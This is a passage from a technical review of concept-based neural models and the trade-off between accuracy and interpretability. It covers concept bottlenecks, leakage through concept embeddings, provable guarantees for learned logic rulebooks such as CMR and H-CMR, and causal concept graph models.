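# Verifiable and causally transparent concept-based models, and the accuracy cost of interpretability

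## Concept bottlenecks and why they were expected to cost accuracy

Concept-based models are neural networks that predict human-named properties of an input, called concepts, and use them to reach an answer. Given a knee x-ray, such a network scores concepts such as "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space", then uses the scores to grade the arthritis. An ordinary network goes from pixels to grade with no layer that a radiologist could read, which is why people call it a black box. The standard concept-based design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in which the answer depends only on the concept scores. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on CBMs, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

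Concept bottlenecks were in use before they had that name. Systems from 2009 recognised faces and animals from lists of attributes, but end-to-end neural networks soon outperformed them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to that result. The result is rather weak evidence for a trade-off, because the early systems did not use deep networks and the comparison therefore could not separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of older technology. *Clarity* (2026) adds more telling evidence from the following decade, when methods for recognising unseen classes from their attributes often gained accuracy on the classes by losing accuracy on the attributes.

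### The two parts and how to train them

A CBM has a concept encoder, g, which turns the input x into k concept scores, and a task predictor, f, which turns those scores into the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues build one from an existing network by resizing a layer to k neurons and adding a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept. Their knee model uses ten concepts that radiologists already grade by eye. Its encoder is a standard image network, and its task predictor is a small three-layer network. In their second model, which identifies birds, the task predictor is a single linear layer that multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results.

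Training requires x-rays that carry both a grade and concept labels. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' true labels while g learns separately from the images, so f receives g's imperfect scores for the first time when the model goes into use. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's actual outputs, which lets f adjust to the errors that g tends to make. Joint training fits both at once by minimising, over all training examples, the loss

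L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where y is the true answer, cⱼ the true value of concept j, and λ a weight that the builder chooses. As λ approaches zero the concept labels stop mattering and the result is a black box; as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues settled on λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds. The appeal of joint training is that g can bend its version of "bone spurs" in whatever direction improves the grade. That is also the worry about it.

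At test time, a radiologist who spots a wrong concept score can replace it with the correct value, and f recomputes the grade. This correction is called a ground-truth intervention, and black-box models have no equivalent.

### Where the accuracy goes

A concept bottleneck can lose accuracy because the concepts leave out information the task needs, or because the task predictor is too simple to combine the information they contain. Papers often report these two losses as one gap, though each loss needs a different fix.

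Take missing information first, with invented numbers. Suppose the knee model has just two yes-or-no concepts and must decide whether the arthritis is severe.

| Bone spurs | Narrowed joint space | Share of x-rays | Most common answer | Cases with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 25% | not severe | 100% |
| yes | yes | 25% | severe | 90% |
| no | yes | 25% | severe | 70% |
| yes | no | 25% | not severe | 60% |

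Every x-ray in a row gives f the same input, so f must return the same answer for all of them. It does best by returning the most common class in each row, which gives an accuracy of 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.60) = 0.80. In general, the ceiling is Σ P(c) · max P(y | c), which multiplies the frequency of each combination of concept values c by the share of its largest class, then adds the results. A deeper f, more data or better logic rules do not raise this ceiling. A black box can exceed 80 percent if the pixels contain further evidence, such as calcification, that separates the mixed cases. If they don't, the black box is also limited to 80 percent, and the bottleneck does not lower the achievable accuracy.

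Restricting a model to concepts does not lower its best possible accuracy when the concepts contain everything the input can reveal about the answer. Knab and colleagues say the design assumes this, meaning that the answer is independent of the input once the concepts are given. A concept set that breaks this assumption is incomplete. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives the best possible accuracy for concepts that vary continuously. In its setup, the sign of a hidden quantity τ decides the answer, and known concepts, unknown concepts and noise all contribute to τ. The best concept-only classifier uses the sign of S, the expected value of τ given the known concepts, and errs whenever the remainder R = τ − S flips that sign. If everything follows a normal distribution, the classifier's accuracy is 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(σ_S/σ_R), where σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of S and R. When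 S and R vary equally, that is 75 percent.

A predictor that is too simple loses accuracy even with a complete concept set. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the standard example, in which the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts holds. The two concepts completely determine the answer, but a weighted sum with a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations right.

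*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) shows both losses on the same task. The experiment trained bottlenecks to add two handwritten digits, with the identity of each digit as the concepts. A prediction counted as right only if the yes-or-no output for every possible sum was right. A small neural network as task predictor scored 97.41 percent, and a linear layer on the same concepts scored 0.00. The linear layer fails for the same reason as in the two-concept case. To answer "is the sum 8?", it would have to accept 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 while rejecting 3 + 4 and 4 + 5. It cannot, because the weights for the accepted pairs add up to the same total as the weights for the rejected pairs.

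Debot and colleagues then removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, and the neural predictor's accuracy fell to 72.51 percent. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a 0 and a 1 now produced the same blank description. If all ten digits are equally common, a predictor that uses only the concepts can get at most about 82 percent of the sums right.

It is harder to tell which loss is at work on real photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tries to do so for CUB, a widely used set of bird photographs, by predicting species from the human concept annotations alone. Logistic regression, a two-layer neural network and boosted decision trees all had similarly low accuracy. This suggests that the annotations lack needed information, because the more flexible predictors would have done better if the only problem were a predictor that was too simple.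 The audit used the annotations of each individual photo. Koh and colleagues instead took a majority vote within each species, so every crow is labeled as having black wings whether or not the photo shows them, and such labels nearly identify the species. The concept set for the same birds can therefore be nearly complete or badly incomplete, depending on how they are labeled.

None of this makes a loss inevitable. Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple linear setting in which the concepts are complete, and compared an independently trained bottleneck with a direct regression from input to answer. As the training set grows, the bottleneck's excess error is at most

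((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times that of the direct model, where d is the number of input dimensions and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With ten concepts, a thousand input dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answer, the bound is one tenth. A few clean, sufficient concepts can thus make learning easier, and the expectation of a cost really concerns the other cases, where the concepts are incomplete or the predictor has to stay simple enough to read. Knab and colleagues note that the obvious repairs, more concepts or a more complex f, recover accuracy at the price of interpretability.

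### Hard scores, soft scores and concept embeddings

The ceiling applies only if the predictor f receives no information beyond the concept values, and in practice it often receives more. A hard concept score is 0 or 1, whereas a soft score keeps the encoder's confidence, say 0.83, which can vary with image features that have little to do with the concept. This extra information is called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave a network soft scores for "is a four" and "is a five" on images containing neither digit. The network could still tell odd from even 69 percent of the time, while the true concept labels would allow only chance accuracy.

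Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the channel on purpose. For each concept their network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for the case where the concept is present and c⁻ for the case where it is absent. A scoring function reads both and returns a probability p that the concept is present. The network then mixes the vectors in that proportion,

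c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

and passes the mixed vectors for all concepts, joined end to end, to f. With vectors of length m, the task predictor receives k × m numbers where a plain bottleneck would supply k. Correcting a concept remains easy: a person who sees a bone spur that the model missed sets p to 1, and the mixture becomes c⁺. During training the method makes such corrections at random, a quarter of the time in the main experiments, so that f learns to respond to them.

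When two x-rays both certainly show bone spurs, a bottleneck with hard scores passes on a 1 for each. A concept embedding model passes on a different c⁺ vector for each, computed from that image, and the difference can encode the size of the spur or something unrelated to spurs that helps predict the grade. In the bird data, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that among photos with the same value for "has white wings", that concept's vectors form smaller clusters by species. They took this as a sign of rich semantics. It also means that the white-wings vector contains a good deal of information about the species that white wings do not explain.

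The paper, subtitled "Beyond the Accuracy-Explainability Trade-Off", presents the design as the first concept-based model that does not need to compromise, because its accuracy matched or beat that of black boxes in the paper's tests. It argues that all information still flows through the concepts because the concept labels supervise the whole of each vector. Debot and Marra classify the same vectors as a sidechannel, a path by which the input affects the answer without passing through the named concepts. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make the more general objection that a component that can predict a concept may also encode other information.

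The digit-sum results support the objectors. Debot and colleagues found that a concept embedding model without the concepts for 0 and 1 reached 92.94 percent accuracy, well above the roughly 82 percent possible with the remaining concepts alone. The vectors named after other digits must therefore have carried information about zeros and ones to the task predictor.

Besides using vectors, a model can pass more information through the bottleneck by choosing among several functions from concepts to answer. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) does this with readable functions and reports that the extra functions recover accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. If accuracy rises above the ceiling set by the concept values, the choice of function must depend on something else in the input.

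### Causal vocabulary

A plain bottleneck feeds every concept straight into the answer, as if each were a direct cause. If "smoking" and "cough" both feed a diagnosis of lung cancer, for example, a reader may conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*). Some newer designs therefore arrange the concepts in a graph.

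A directed acyclic graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a background term for influences outside the graph. The do-operator, written do(X = x), fixes X at a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant, which removes every arrow into X and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose smoking causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes coughing. Hearing a person cough makes it more likely that they smoke. Making the person cough, do(cough = yes), does not affect smoking or bronchitis, while do(smoking = yes) raises the chance of both bronchitis and a cough. A counterfactual question concerns one particular case, such as whether a patient who smoked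 and coughed would have coughed without ever having smoked.

A do-intervention sets a concept's value with the do-operator. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a ground-truth intervention, which corrects a mistake. To trace what depends on a concept inside the model, a do-intervention may set it to a value known to be false.

A model is causally transparent if a user can see and manipulate the cause-effect structure of its reasoning, and causally reliable if that structure agrees with the world. De Felice and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that uses both a digit and its colour to decide whether the digit is even. The model is transparent because anyone can see that it uses both, but it is not reliable because colour has no bearing on whether a number is even.

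### Recurring datasets and the question they must answer

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets:

- MNIST-Addition: pairs of handwritten digits, where the answer is their sum and the concepts, the identities of the two digits, are sufficient.
- CelebA: more than 200,000 photos of celebrities with 40 attributes such as "beard", from which each paper picks its own concepts and its own answer, so that scores from different papers may not be comparable.
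- CUB: 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, usually with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.
- CEBaB: restaurant reviews, with concepts such as the quality of the food and the noise level, and the overall verdict as the answer.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour photos in ten classes such as ships and frogs, with no concept labels, so that model builders must supply the concepts themselves.

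Papers continue to claim parity on such data. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports matching or exceeding a black-box teacher on six image and two text datasets with a small set of concepts. Seven months earlier, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) still listed an accuracy gap among the design's basic limitations, along with a "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass their concepts entirely.

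Matching a black box's accuracy is not enough to show that a concept-based model has escaped the trade-off. Debot and Marra imagine a model with one unnamed neuron that encodes the answer, followed by a linear layer that reads it off. The formula is perfectly legible and the model can be as accurate as any black box, but its answer does not come from the concepts. One would also have to show that the answer does come from the concepts, that the concept scores respond to the evidence their names suggest, and that a person can follow the step from concepts to answer. When the concept set is incomplete, a model can beat the accuracy ceiling only by using something other than the concept values. It then matters what that something is and whether the people who rely on the model can inspect it.

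## Proofs about models that decide by learned logic rules

When a model's last step is a logical formula, people can prove statements about the model before using it, for example that it never grades a knee as severe without having found bone spurs. Such a proof covers every combination of concepts, including those that appear in none of the test x-rays. The main design of this kind is the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) of 2024, which Debot and colleagues describe as provably verifiable and able to represent anything a black box can. Both descriptions are correct, but the two properties conflict, because there is nothing to prove about a model whose rules let it give any answer.

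### How the model reaches an answer

A knee model might have three concepts: bone spurs, narrowed joint space and calcification. A concept encoder scores each one from the x-ray, as in a plain bottleneck. The CMR experiments then used a 50 percent threshold to turn such scores into yes or no. CMR replaces the usual task predictor with a rulebook, a fixed list of logic rules for the answer "severe".

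Each rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. A concept's role in a rule can be positive (it must be present), negative (it must be absent) or irrelevant. In the rule "severe if there are bone spurs and no calcification", spurs are positive, calcification is negative and joint space is irrelevant. With k concepts there are 3^k possible rules. The builder caps the size of the rulebook, at 3 to 20 rules per answer in the experiments.

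A separate neural network, the rule selector, reads the x-ray and assigns a probability to each rule in the book. The model evaluates the rules on the predicted concepts by ordinary logic and adds up the probabilities of those that hold:

p(yes | x) = Σⱼ p(rule j | x) · [rule j holds]

The bracket equals 1 if the concepts meet every condition of rule j, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the encoder finds spurs and a narrowed joint space but no calcification, and the rulebook contains "severe if spurs and narrowed joint space" and "severe if calcification". If the selector assigns 90 percent of its weight to the rule about spurs, the probability of "severe" is 0.9. If it assigns 90 percent to the calcification rule instead, the answer flips because the same concept values give a probability of 0.1.

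The Deep Concept Reasoner, a design from 2023, also predicts with a readable rule, but a network generates a new rule for each input. According to Debot and colleagues, a user can read the rule behind any one prediction but cannot verify anything in advance, because there is no complete list of rules to inspect. A checker could try to allow for every rule the network might generate. If that means all 3^k conjunctions, the checker could never exclude an answer, because some of them hold and others fail for any given concept values. Proofs about CMR are possible because its list of rules is short and stays the same for every input.

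### Why the rules resemble typical cases

Training adjusts the encoder, the rules and the selector together to maximize the probability of the concept labels and answers in the training data. To make the rules trainable with gradients, the model stores each one as a vector, which a small network decodes into three probabilities per concept, one for each role. After training, each concept keeps only its most probable role in each rule.

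A good fit does not guarantee sensible rules. If every severe case that uses a certain rule has bone spurs, the rule predicts equally well whether spurs are positive or irrelevant. Debot and colleagues therefore add a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective that pushes each rule to describe a typical positive case. For every positive training case, it multiplies the following quantity over all concepts:

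0.5 · p(irrelevant) + p(role that matches the label)

The regularizer gives a score of 1 to a matching role, 0.5 to irrelevance and 0 to a contradicting role. When spurs are present in every case that uses the rule, the positive role therefore scores highest. When spurs are present in only half of those cases, the concept should be treated as irrelevant, but an even split between the positive and negative roles gets the same score. The ordinary prediction term breaks the tie because it is highest when the concept is irrelevant.

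The regularizer applies only to positive cases. A rule that accurately describes a case holds for it, so the model cannot use that rule to make a negative prediction. The selector must instead pick a rule that fails, and any failing rule will do, even one unrelated to the case. The selected rule is therefore a meaningful reason for predicting "severe" but not for predicting "not severe", which Debot and colleagues list as a limitation.

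### Checking a small rulebook

A set of formulas entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which the formulas are true. Model checking, in its plainest form, goes through the situations one by one and looks for an exception. Debot and colleagues illustrate the translation of a rulebook into logic with two concepts and two rules, "y if c₁" and "y if c₁ and not c₂". With s₁ and s₂ standing for the selection of each rule, the model becomes

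(exactly one of s₁, s₂) and (y if and only if (s₁ and c₁) or (s₂ and c₁ and not c₂))

The formula does not describe how the selector chooses. It leaves the choice open, so a proof has to hold for either rule.

| c₁ | c₂ | Answer with "y if c₁" | Answer with "y if c₁ and not c₂" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no |

The formula entails "y implies c₁", because both answers are "no" wherever c₁ is absent. It does not entail "y implies not c₂". In the counterexample, s₁, c₁ and c₂ are true and s₂ is false. The model then uses the rule "y if c₁", so it answers "yes" even though c₂ is present.

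Many useful properties can be checked without filling in such a table. For example, "never yes without spurs" follows if every rule in the rulebook either requires spurs or can never hold, which a person can check by reading the list. The opposite guarantee, "always yes when spurs and narrowing are both present", is much harder to get because the selector might pick any rule, so every rule would have to hold in that situation. In the small example, "c₁ without c₂ implies y" passes because both rules agree there, but the rules in a rulebook of twenty different prototypes will seldom all agree.

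### Digits and faces

On MNIST-Addition, CMR learned exactly the right rules in every run. For example, it learned one rule for the sum 3 for each pair of digits that adds up to 3, and each rule requires its two digits and excludes the other eighteen digit concepts. Debot and colleagues verified that whenever the model affirms a sum, it has not predicted two different digits for the same image. The learned rules also support a stronger statement, that whenever the model affirms "the sum is 3", the predicted digits add up to 3.

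The reverse does not follow, because the selector can pick the wrong rule. If the encoder correctly reads a 1 and a 2 but the selector picks the rule for 0 and 3, that rule fails and the model denies that the sum is 3. The selector was reliable in tests, since accuracy reached 100 percent once the experimenters supplied the true digits, but the proof does not cover its reliability.

For CelebA, Debot and colleagues trained a model on twelve concepts and verified that it never predicts wavy hair for a bald person. The rulebook has three rules for wavy hair. Two of them require "not bald". The third requires all twelve concepts at once, including "bald" and "blond hair", and they treat it as a rule that can never hold because nobody is both. This assumes that the encoder never predicts "bald" and "blond hair" together, but it predicts them separately and the architecture does not prevent it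 from predicting both. If the encoder predicted all twelve concepts and the selector picked the third rule, the model would predict wavy hair for a bald person. This is very unlikely, but the rulebook alone does not rule it out.

The printed rules also imply that this model never classifies a bald person as male, although the paper does not draw this conclusion. The answer "male" also has three rules, of which two require "not bald" and one requires all twelve concepts at once, so the same argument applies. The regularizer is a likely cause. Most men in the photographs have hair, so "not bald" fits the typical case and the exceptions count for little. An overall accuracy score can hide such a flaw if few photographs show bald people, but anyone who reads the rules can easily find it, which is probably the best argument for a checkable rulebook.

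### Why universality and guarantees conflict

A plain bottleneck cannot exceed the accuracy ceiling that its concepts impose. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR has no such ceiling. Given enough rules, it is a universal classifier, meaning that it can represent any mapping from inputs to yes-or-no answers that a neural network can, whatever the concepts are. The proof uses three rules:

- yes in all circumstances (every concept irrelevant);
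- yes if all concepts are present (every concept positive);
- yes if all concepts are absent (every concept negative).

The selector can answer yes by picking the rule that always holds, and no by picking a rule that fails. The rule that requires every concept to be present fails if at least one is missing, and the rule that requires every concept to be absent fails if none is missing. The selector can therefore produce either answer for any concept values, and since it is a neural network that takes the raw input, the whole model can copy any black box.

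With these rules, the concepts don't affect the prediction. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that the selector then "simply becomes a proxy for y", and that the model's interpretability depends entirely on which rules it learns.

The conflict also arises in less extreme cases. Call a combination of concept values open if some rules in the book hold for it and others fail, and closed if all the rules agree. For an open combination, the selector can produce either answer. A provable statement about concepts and answers has to exclude some answer for some combination, so it needs at least one closed combination. But a rulebook that can match any black box, whatever the concepts, needs every combination to be open, so it can't support such a proof. A closed combination doesn't reduce accuracy if the answer it forces is always right, as with the digit sums, but it does when the concepts are too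 few to determine the answer.

Training sometimes produces rulebooks that allow any answer, whatever the concept values. When the CelebA model had a single concept, "five o'clock shadow", it learned three rules for each of its three answers: always yes, yes with the shadow, and yes without it. The universality proof uses exactly these rules. Accuracy stayed high as the number of concepts shrank, but with only one concept left, the concepts cannot be the reason. Debot and colleagues agree that the rules are not meaningful here, and consider this natural with one concept.

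The CEBaB restaurant reviews are a less obvious case, because the model has twelve concepts and several of its rules seem sensible. One rule gives a negative verdict when the food is bad, the service is not good, and some conditions on noise and ambience hold. But for both "negative" and "positive", the rulebook also contains a rule with no conditions, which is always satisfied, and at least one rule that requires the food to be good, bad and unknown at the same time, which never is. Nothing can therefore be proved about how this model's verdict depends on the concepts, since either verdict is possible for every realistic combination of them.

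When a model adds handwritten digits without concepts for 0 and 1, proofs cover only part of its behavior. The rulebooks for "the sum is 3" and "the sum is 4" both contain a rule for a 3 with no other named digit. The concept values for an image pair of 1 and 3 therefore fit both sums, and the selector has to distinguish them using the pixels. One can still prove that the model never predicts a sum of 4 when it detects a 9, but this guarantee does not cover the distinction between sums of 3 and 4 that lifts the model's accuracy above the ceiling.

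### What a proof leaves out

A proof about CMR covers all concept values and all choices of rule, but not the encoder. "Never male if bald" is a statement about the concept score called "bald", which may not respond to baldness in the photograph. The proof also does not cover how the selector chooses a rule, which is easier to overlook because the rules look like a full description of the model.

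In an experiment with coloured digits, the task was to tell whether a digit is even. Each digit was randomly red or green, and both colours were among the concepts. CMR correctly learned that colour is irrelevant in every rule. Colour could still affect the answer, because the selector that picks the rule reads the image, colour included. For example, using the same rulebook, it could pick "even if the digit is 2" for a red 2, which holds, and "even if the digit is 4" for a green 2, which fails.

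Debot and colleagues suggest that experts could ensure counterfactual fairness by editing the rules to make a sensitive concept, such as a person's sex, irrelevant. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision would have been the same had the person's sex been different. Editing the rules removes the concept from the step that evaluates them, but the selector can still pick rules according to sex, so the edit alone cannot ensure fairness.

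One remedy is to feed the selector only the predicted concepts, as the experimenters did for ordinary MNIST-Addition. If those predictions are yes-or-no values, the answer depends on the concepts alone. The accuracy ceiling then returns, but it does no harm on that task because the digits determine the sum.

The proofs also assume yes-or-no concepts, so a logical guarantee may fail if the model multiplies soft scores instead. Suppose the only rule is "severe if spurs and narrowed joint space", and the encoder gives each concept a score of 60 percent. Both concepts count as present, so the rule gives "severe". But the product of the scores is 36 percent, so the model predicts "not severe".

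### How much checking costs

Debot's co-authors and others have tried to say in general when such checks are feasible. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, start from a practical criterion: a system is interpretable to a user who can accurately forecast its outputs. Their example is a thermostat with an unlabeled wheel and display. A user turns the wheel to 6, the display shows 1, and the room is uncomfortable. The user can also reason that position 6 means high heat, and that high heat is uncomfortable. Both routes lead to the same conclusion. The name for this agreement is inference equivariance, and in symbols it requires

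h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x

where m is the model, h is the user's own reasoning and τ translates the model's variables into the user's terms. One can translate the input and then reason about it, or run the model and then translate its output, and the result must be the same.

Checking this directly means going through a table of all possible inputs. With n yes-or-no variables, the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is about a thousand for ten variables, a million for twenty, and 5 × 10³³ for the 112 attributes usually used in CUB. Barbiero and colleagues reduce the work by checking one step at a time. Once a user knows a step's direct inputs, nothing further back matters for understanding that step. A person can therefore examine the path from concepts to answer without examining the path from pixels to concepts, which they note needs a separate check.

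*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proves that with k concepts in place of d input features, a user can verify equivariance in at most 2^k steps. For a ten-by-ten black-and-white image and ten concepts, that is 1,024 steps instead of about 10³⁰. The theorem assumes that the concept set is complete (the concepts keep essentially all the information about the answer), that there is no sidechannel (the input adds nothing once the concepts are known), and that the concepts have sound meanings (each concept name picks out the same objects for the model as for the user). These assumptions are in dispute for most concept-based models.

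Even then, the computation needed doubles with each added concept. The theorem also has a converse, that no fewer conditions would suffice, but its proof counts the rows of a table and so applies only to brute-force checking. Someone who knows the form of a function can often check it with less computation. For example, one can see that a rule never holds without spurs by reading the rule, whether there are ten concepts or a hundred. For harder properties, Debot and colleagues point to existing verification software, which can often handle large formulas, although no known method is fast in the worst case.

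For incomplete concept sets, both theory papers recommend the approach CMR uses, which *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* calls "neural generation and interpretable execution". A neural network generates the concept values and the parameters of a simple function, and the model then runs that function in steps a person can follow. In a driving example, the network detects an ambulance and gives it a weight of 2 in favour of braking, and a weighted sum then determines the decision. Since the weights can change with every image, the model can be as flexible as a black box. That flexibility makes its behaviour on new inputs unpredictable, so Barbiero and colleagues suggest choosing the parameters from a fixed memory, as CMR does with its rules. A checker then has to consider at most R · 2^k cases for R rules.

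Barbiero and colleagues compare this to a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which one. The user only has to understand one knob at a time. But someone who wants to predict next month's temperature also has to know how the light works, and the light corresponds to a neural network in CMR.

### From forecasting to symmetries

Two sequels from 2026 put stricter conditions on interpretability. In the position paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that being able to forecast a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. They define interpretability through symmetries, which are changes that leave some property of the model intact, and hypothesise that four symmetries suffice. They add the requirement that the model's function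 have a form the user can reason with. For example, a model that computes "exactly one of two concepts holds" is not interpretable to a student who can reason only with weighted sums, because the student cannot simulate it, but it is interpretable to a researcher who can reason with more kinds of function.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), uses three symmetries to derive constraints that builders can add to the training objective or build into the architecture. One constraint is that the output must not change when the concepts stay the same. CMR violates it whenever its selector reads the raw input and picks a different rule for the same concept values. CMR satisfies another constraint, which requires only that the function from concepts to answer has a tractable form when all else is fixed. The group's 2025 theory presented choosing rules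 by input as a way to gain accuracy "while preserving interpretability", but under the 2026 constraints this choice preserves only part of interpretability.

Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is an artefact of model design". Their own analysis is more cautious than this sentence. It shows that a model satisfying all three symmetries can know no more about the answer than its concepts do, and often knows less because of its restricted form. To recover what is missing, they add a residual, which is an extra term computed from the full input:

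f(x) = F(c(x)) + r(x)

The combined score has an interpretable part, F, and a residual, r. They train F so that r cannot influence it, so a user can switch r off and get the same F that training without a residual would have produced. They also require that setting a concept to a new value change the combined score by exactly as much as it changes F.

Both conditions are useful, but a proof about F does not carry over to f, the combined model that adds a residual to F's score. Suppose F provably never predicts "severe" without spurs, and it gives a spur-free x-ray a score of −1, where any score above zero means severe. A residual of +2 raises the total to +1, so f predicts "severe". The residual is therefore a sidechannel. This design makes it easy to separate the accurate model f from the provable model F, but they are still different models.

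### Rules for the concepts as well

CMR uses logic only in the last step, and a neural network predicts every concept directly. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-CMR, a hierarchical version that also keeps a separate list of learned rules for predicting each concept. A driving model might derive "danger in front" from "pedestrian present", and then "press the brakes" from "danger in front".

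The rules define a graph, with an arrow from concept A to concept B whenever A appears in a rule for B. A circular definition would make the model impossible to evaluate, so training assigns each concept a number, and a rule may mention only concepts with a higher number than the one it defines. The numbers rise with every step back through the definitions, so no chain of rules can return to its start. Debot and colleagues prove that every setting of the model's parameters yields a graph without cycles, and that the model can represent any such graph.

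To make a prediction, the model first uses an encoder to score the source concepts, whose rules are all empty, and to compute an embedding, a vector that carries further information about the input. It then works through the remaining concepts in the graph. At each one, a selector network uses the concept's parents and the embedding to assign probabilities to the rules, and the model evaluates the rules on the parents. The model applies a threshold to turn each result into yes or no before moving on. An exact calculation would instead have to sum over all possible combinations of parent values, which soon becomes infeasible.

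This lets a checker prove more, because guarantees can be chained. If every braking rule requires danger, and every danger rule requires an obstacle, then the model never brakes without an obstacle. A user can also see how one concept contributes to another, whereas earlier graph-based designs, according to the authors, show only that it contributes.

However, H-CMR has the limits of CMR at every node of its graph. Source concepts remain black-box predictions, and the embedding gives each selector information that the named concepts lack. H-CMR is a universal classifier with as few as two rules per concept. For example, the rules for "danger in front" could be "danger if there is a pedestrian" and "danger if there is no pedestrian". Exactly one of them holds in any scene, so a selector with information about the pedestrian can produce either answer by choosing between the rules. The embedding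 then determines the value of "danger in front", even though the concept has a rule and a parent in the graph.

Debot and colleagues also stress that the graph shows how the model derives one concept from another, and that they do not try to learn what causes what in the data. The method allows a rule that derives "pedestrian present" from "press the brakes" just as readily as the reverse.

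## Proofs about models that reason through a causal graph of concepts

H-CMR uses its graph to derive one concept from another. Two other designs from 2025 use a graph to predict what happens when someone changes a concept by hand. The Causal Concept Graph Model (Causal CGM) learns its graph during training, while the Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Model (C2BM) starts from a graph that should match real-world cause and effect. With either model, a user can prove in advance that changing one concept will not affect another variable. These proofs are sound, but they cover only changes to concept values while the image stays the same. The image can also affect the answer in other ways.

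For example, an insurer's model might read a chest x-ray and predict whether the person smokes, whether they have bronchitis, and how large a surcharge they should pay, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How a Causal CGM learns its graph

Dominici and colleagues drop the distinction between concepts and answer. "Smoker", "bronchitis" and "surcharge" are variables of the same kind, and any of them may help to predict any other. But if the model needs "smoker" to predict "bronchitis" and vice versa, it cannot predict either.

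Their solution is to predict every variable twice. For each variable i, an encoder computes a latent factor uᵢ from the image, which is a vector with no human-given meaning. The model first predicts a copy of the variable, v′ᵢ, from uᵢ. It then predicts the variable itself, vᵢ, using the copies of the other variables but never its own copy. All arrows between variables run from the layer of copies to the final layer, so there are no circles even if every variable depends on every other. The whole model is

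p(v, v′, u | x) = Πᵢ p(vᵢ | copies of its parents, uᵢ) · p(v′ᵢ | uᵢ) · p(uᵢ | x)

A table of learned weights, the adjacency matrix A, holds the strength of each arrow. The starting weights come from the training labels. They measure how uncertain one label remains once the other is known, a quantity that can differ between the two directions. During training, the model drops any weight below a threshold, which keeps the graph sparse. A penalty discourages circles:

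Tr[(I + (β/k) · A∘A)ᵏ] − k

Here k is the number of variables, I is the identity matrix and β is a constant. A∘A squares each weight so none is negative. Raising the matrix to a power adds up the strength of all paths between each pair of variables, and the trace, Tr, picks out the paths that return to where they began. If there are none, the trace is k and the penalty is zero. If a few weak circles remain after training, the model deletes their smallest weights until no circles are left. A builder can also supply a finished graph and keep it fixed.

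The training objective combines the errors of the copies and the final variables with the penalty on cycles. While training the final variables, the method replaces every predicted copy with its true label. Dominici and colleagues write this as a do-operation, do(v′ = v), and say that it reduces leakage and prepares the model for do-interventions. However, because the values are always the true ones, this step never pairs an x-ray of healthy lungs with a forced "bronchitis", so the model's response to such a combination is an extrapolation.

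Causal CGMs can be trained with an optional term that sets variables to each of their two values and rewards the model for making the results as different as possible. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, this term raised the average effect of one variable on another from about 7 to 17.5 percentage points. The size of an effect in a Causal CGM therefore depends partly on the training objective, and only the absence of an effect can be proved from the graph.

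After training, the model can "unfold" into chains of cause and effect. It predicts the variables without parents from their latent factors, then their children, and so on through the graph. Unfolding replaces the copies of variables with the variables themselves, which a theorem justifies by showing that the conditional probabilities are the same for both. The proof assumes that all true values are known, as they are in training. In use, a copy and its variable are predicted separately and may disagree, so the theorem does not guarantee that unfolding leaves the outputs unchanged. In a test on synthetic data, accuracy was about the same with one, two or three steps of unfolding.

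After unfolding, a user can trace a surcharge back to bronchitis and from there to smoking. But each variable passes on a mixture of the vectors c⁺ and c⁻, as in a concept embedding model, which is more than a yes or a no. The encoder computes both vectors from the image.

### Two checks and a counterfactual

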